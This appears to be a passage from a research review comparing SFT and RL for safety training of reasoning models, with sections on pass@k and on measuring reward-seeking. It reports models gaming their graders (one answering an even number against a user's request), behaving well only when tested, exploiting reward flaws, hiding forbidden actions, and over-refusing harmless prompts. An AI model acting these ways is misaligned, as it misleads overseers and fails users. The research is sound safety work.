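In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared SFT and RL as ways to make reasoning models safer. They ran SFT on existing safety datasets, including SafeChain and STAR-1. For RL, they used only STAR-1's prompts, and a reward model scored responses from the model being trained. The table gives scores on AttaQ (a set of adversarial questions), the share of risky requests refused on AIR-Bench, and average accuracy on four math and science tests.

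| Model and training | AttaQ safety (0 to 1) | AIR-Bench refusals | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 26% | 54.5% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 25% | 52.7% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 59% | 54.5% |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 66% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 40% | 67.7% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 29% | 64.7% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 51% | 68.1% |
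| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 58% | 68.5% |

RL gave the best safety scores on both models, with refusal rates 7 points higher than the best SFT run. But the choice of SFT dataset mattered much more than the switch to RL, since STAR-1 beat SafeChain by 34 points on the 7B model and 22 on Qwen3-8B. The results only partly support Jia and colleagues' broader claim that SFT harms reasoning, because SafeChain lowered average accuracy on both models but STAR-1 didn't lower it on either.

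SFT on STAR-1 raised the 7B model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. The responses, written by DeepSeek-R1, were more familiar to the 7B model than to Granite. Granite also started with a higher score, so it had less room to improve. RL avoids unfamiliar writing because each model trains on its own responses.

Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain the 7B model was at words such as "wait" and "but", where it often reconsiders its reasoning. On unsafe requests, SFT reduced this uncertainty from 0.24 bits to 0.12, and RL reduced it to 0.09. On competition mathematics, SFT reduced it from 3.12 to 2.73, while RL reduced it only to 3.00. Jia and colleagues infer that RL discourages harmful reasoning without preventing the model from exploring several solutions to a mathematics problem. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't show that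 the change in uncertainty caused the higher scores.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The reward model had learned from preference data that the SFT runs didn't use, so RL had an extra source of information. The published comparison also doesn't test for over-refusal. STAR-1 had already made a similar model refuse about a third of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so some of RL's extra refusals may have come from greater caution rather than better judgement.

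Developers often follow SFT with RL. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) identifies OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, as the first method to align reasoning models using curated chains of reasoning. A model writes its reasoning while shown the relevant safety policy, and SFT followed by RL teaches the finished model to recall and apply the policy itself. The survey reports that the full sequence outperformed earlier methods, which supports using both stages but doesn't show how much each contributed. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a stronger model's reasoning to train a weaker one in this way. It finds that larger teachers give fewer harmful responses to the training requests, so the SFT stage depends on the teacher even if RL follows.

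RL needs varied training situations just as SFT does. Kutasov and colleagues took RL prompts that were mostly harmful requests in simple chats and added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts, leaving the user's request unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the task, mixing in these versions made honeypot scores improve faster during RL, by a small but significant amount. They also report that using their SFT prompts in RL, with suitable rewards, had similar effects to SFT. At Anthropic, the choice of training situations seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice between SFT and RL.

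### A good SFT score can mislead

Teams often choose the SFT model with the highest score for RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested this practice on mathematics in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

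Repeated passes through the data were one reason that higher SFT scores didn't always lead to higher scores after RL. Training for eight epochs instead of two gave better SFT scores but visibly worse scores after RL. Selecting the shortest examples also raised SFT scores quickly and left less to gain from RL. For Qwen3 models, SFT greatly improved the score before RL but not after it, and extra epochs made the final score worse.

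The study's RL algorithm, GRPO, explains how this can happen. It has the model write several responses to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every response fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a 1% chance of success per response, all 16 responses in a group would fail 85% of the time. With a 10% chance, that falls to 19%. SFT can therefore help RL greatly by making success possible, even if the model still fails most of the time.

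The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that one response is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. Suppose model A always solves 40% of problems and never solves the others, while model B has a 30% chance on every problem. Model A has the better pass@1, but its pass@64 is still 40%, while model B's is almost 100%. RL can learn much more from model B's responses, because they include correct answers to problems that model A never solves.

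Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 predicted how models would rank after RL much better than pass@1 did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 compared with 0.69 to 0.78. Among models trained on the same kind of data, loss on unseen examples was also a good predictor, and a high loss suggested that RL would add less. This qualifies Kopiczko and colleagues' case for heavy repetition, since a developer who plans to add RL shouldn't choose the number of passes from the SFT score alone. Some repetition still helped in the Kang experiments, where two passes over half the data usually beat one pass over all of it, before and after RL.

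These findings also make an SFT plateau harder to interpret. More data could leave the SFT score flat but help the model occasionally solve new kinds of problem, and RL could then make those successes routine. Conversely, the score could rise while the model's responses lose variety. Kang and colleagues studied only mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A similar test for conduct would sample many responses to each difficult situation and look for good ones that RL could reinforce.

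### Learning to please the grader

RL can also teach a model to pursue whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late stage of one RL run. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

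A model may act on such beliefs without writing them down, so the researchers changed the beliefs directly with document training. One copy of a model read documents implying that its grader rewarded a certain programming style and its developers preferred another. A second copy read the reverse. The researchers then measured

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of the style when the grader favours it} - \text{rate when the developers favour it}.$$

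If the copies used the style 80% of the time in one case and 30% in the other, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model with only a general preference for the style would use it equally often in both cases, so its gap would be zero. A model that followed its developers would have a negative gap.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this test to versions of o3 from successive points in an RL run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as RL went on. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed closer to zero, so the model hadn't just become more obedient in general. In two tests where honesty meant failing a task or accepting a penalty, the late version's honesty also depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

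The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards had a gap of 86 points on one programming feature, compared with 33 for the original model. The method also correctly identified which authority each of three other models favoured. The researchers had made those three with SFT, so SFT can also teach a model to please its grader if the demonstrations contain that behaviour. Leaving out RL removes one source of reward-seeking but doesn't guarantee its absence.

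These findings make the improvement in OpenAI's document experiment harder to interpret. All but one of the chat test scores rose during RL, even without safety training. A model might behave better because it reasons better about the situation, or because it recognises a test and gives the response it expects a grader to want. OpenAI didn't control for whether the model recognised tests, and lists this as a limitation. Højmark and colleagues warn that an aligned model and a reward-seeking one can look identical while a grader is watching. Further training against bad behaviour may then change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward.

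Better demonstrations and documents can't make up for badly designed rewards. Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods are "not a replacement for good RL training". They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in an environment that encourages this. They recommend closer monitoring during training and rewards consistent with the constitution.

Training for every Claude model released from Opus 4.5 onwards already included their methods, and problems remained. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The December update also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.
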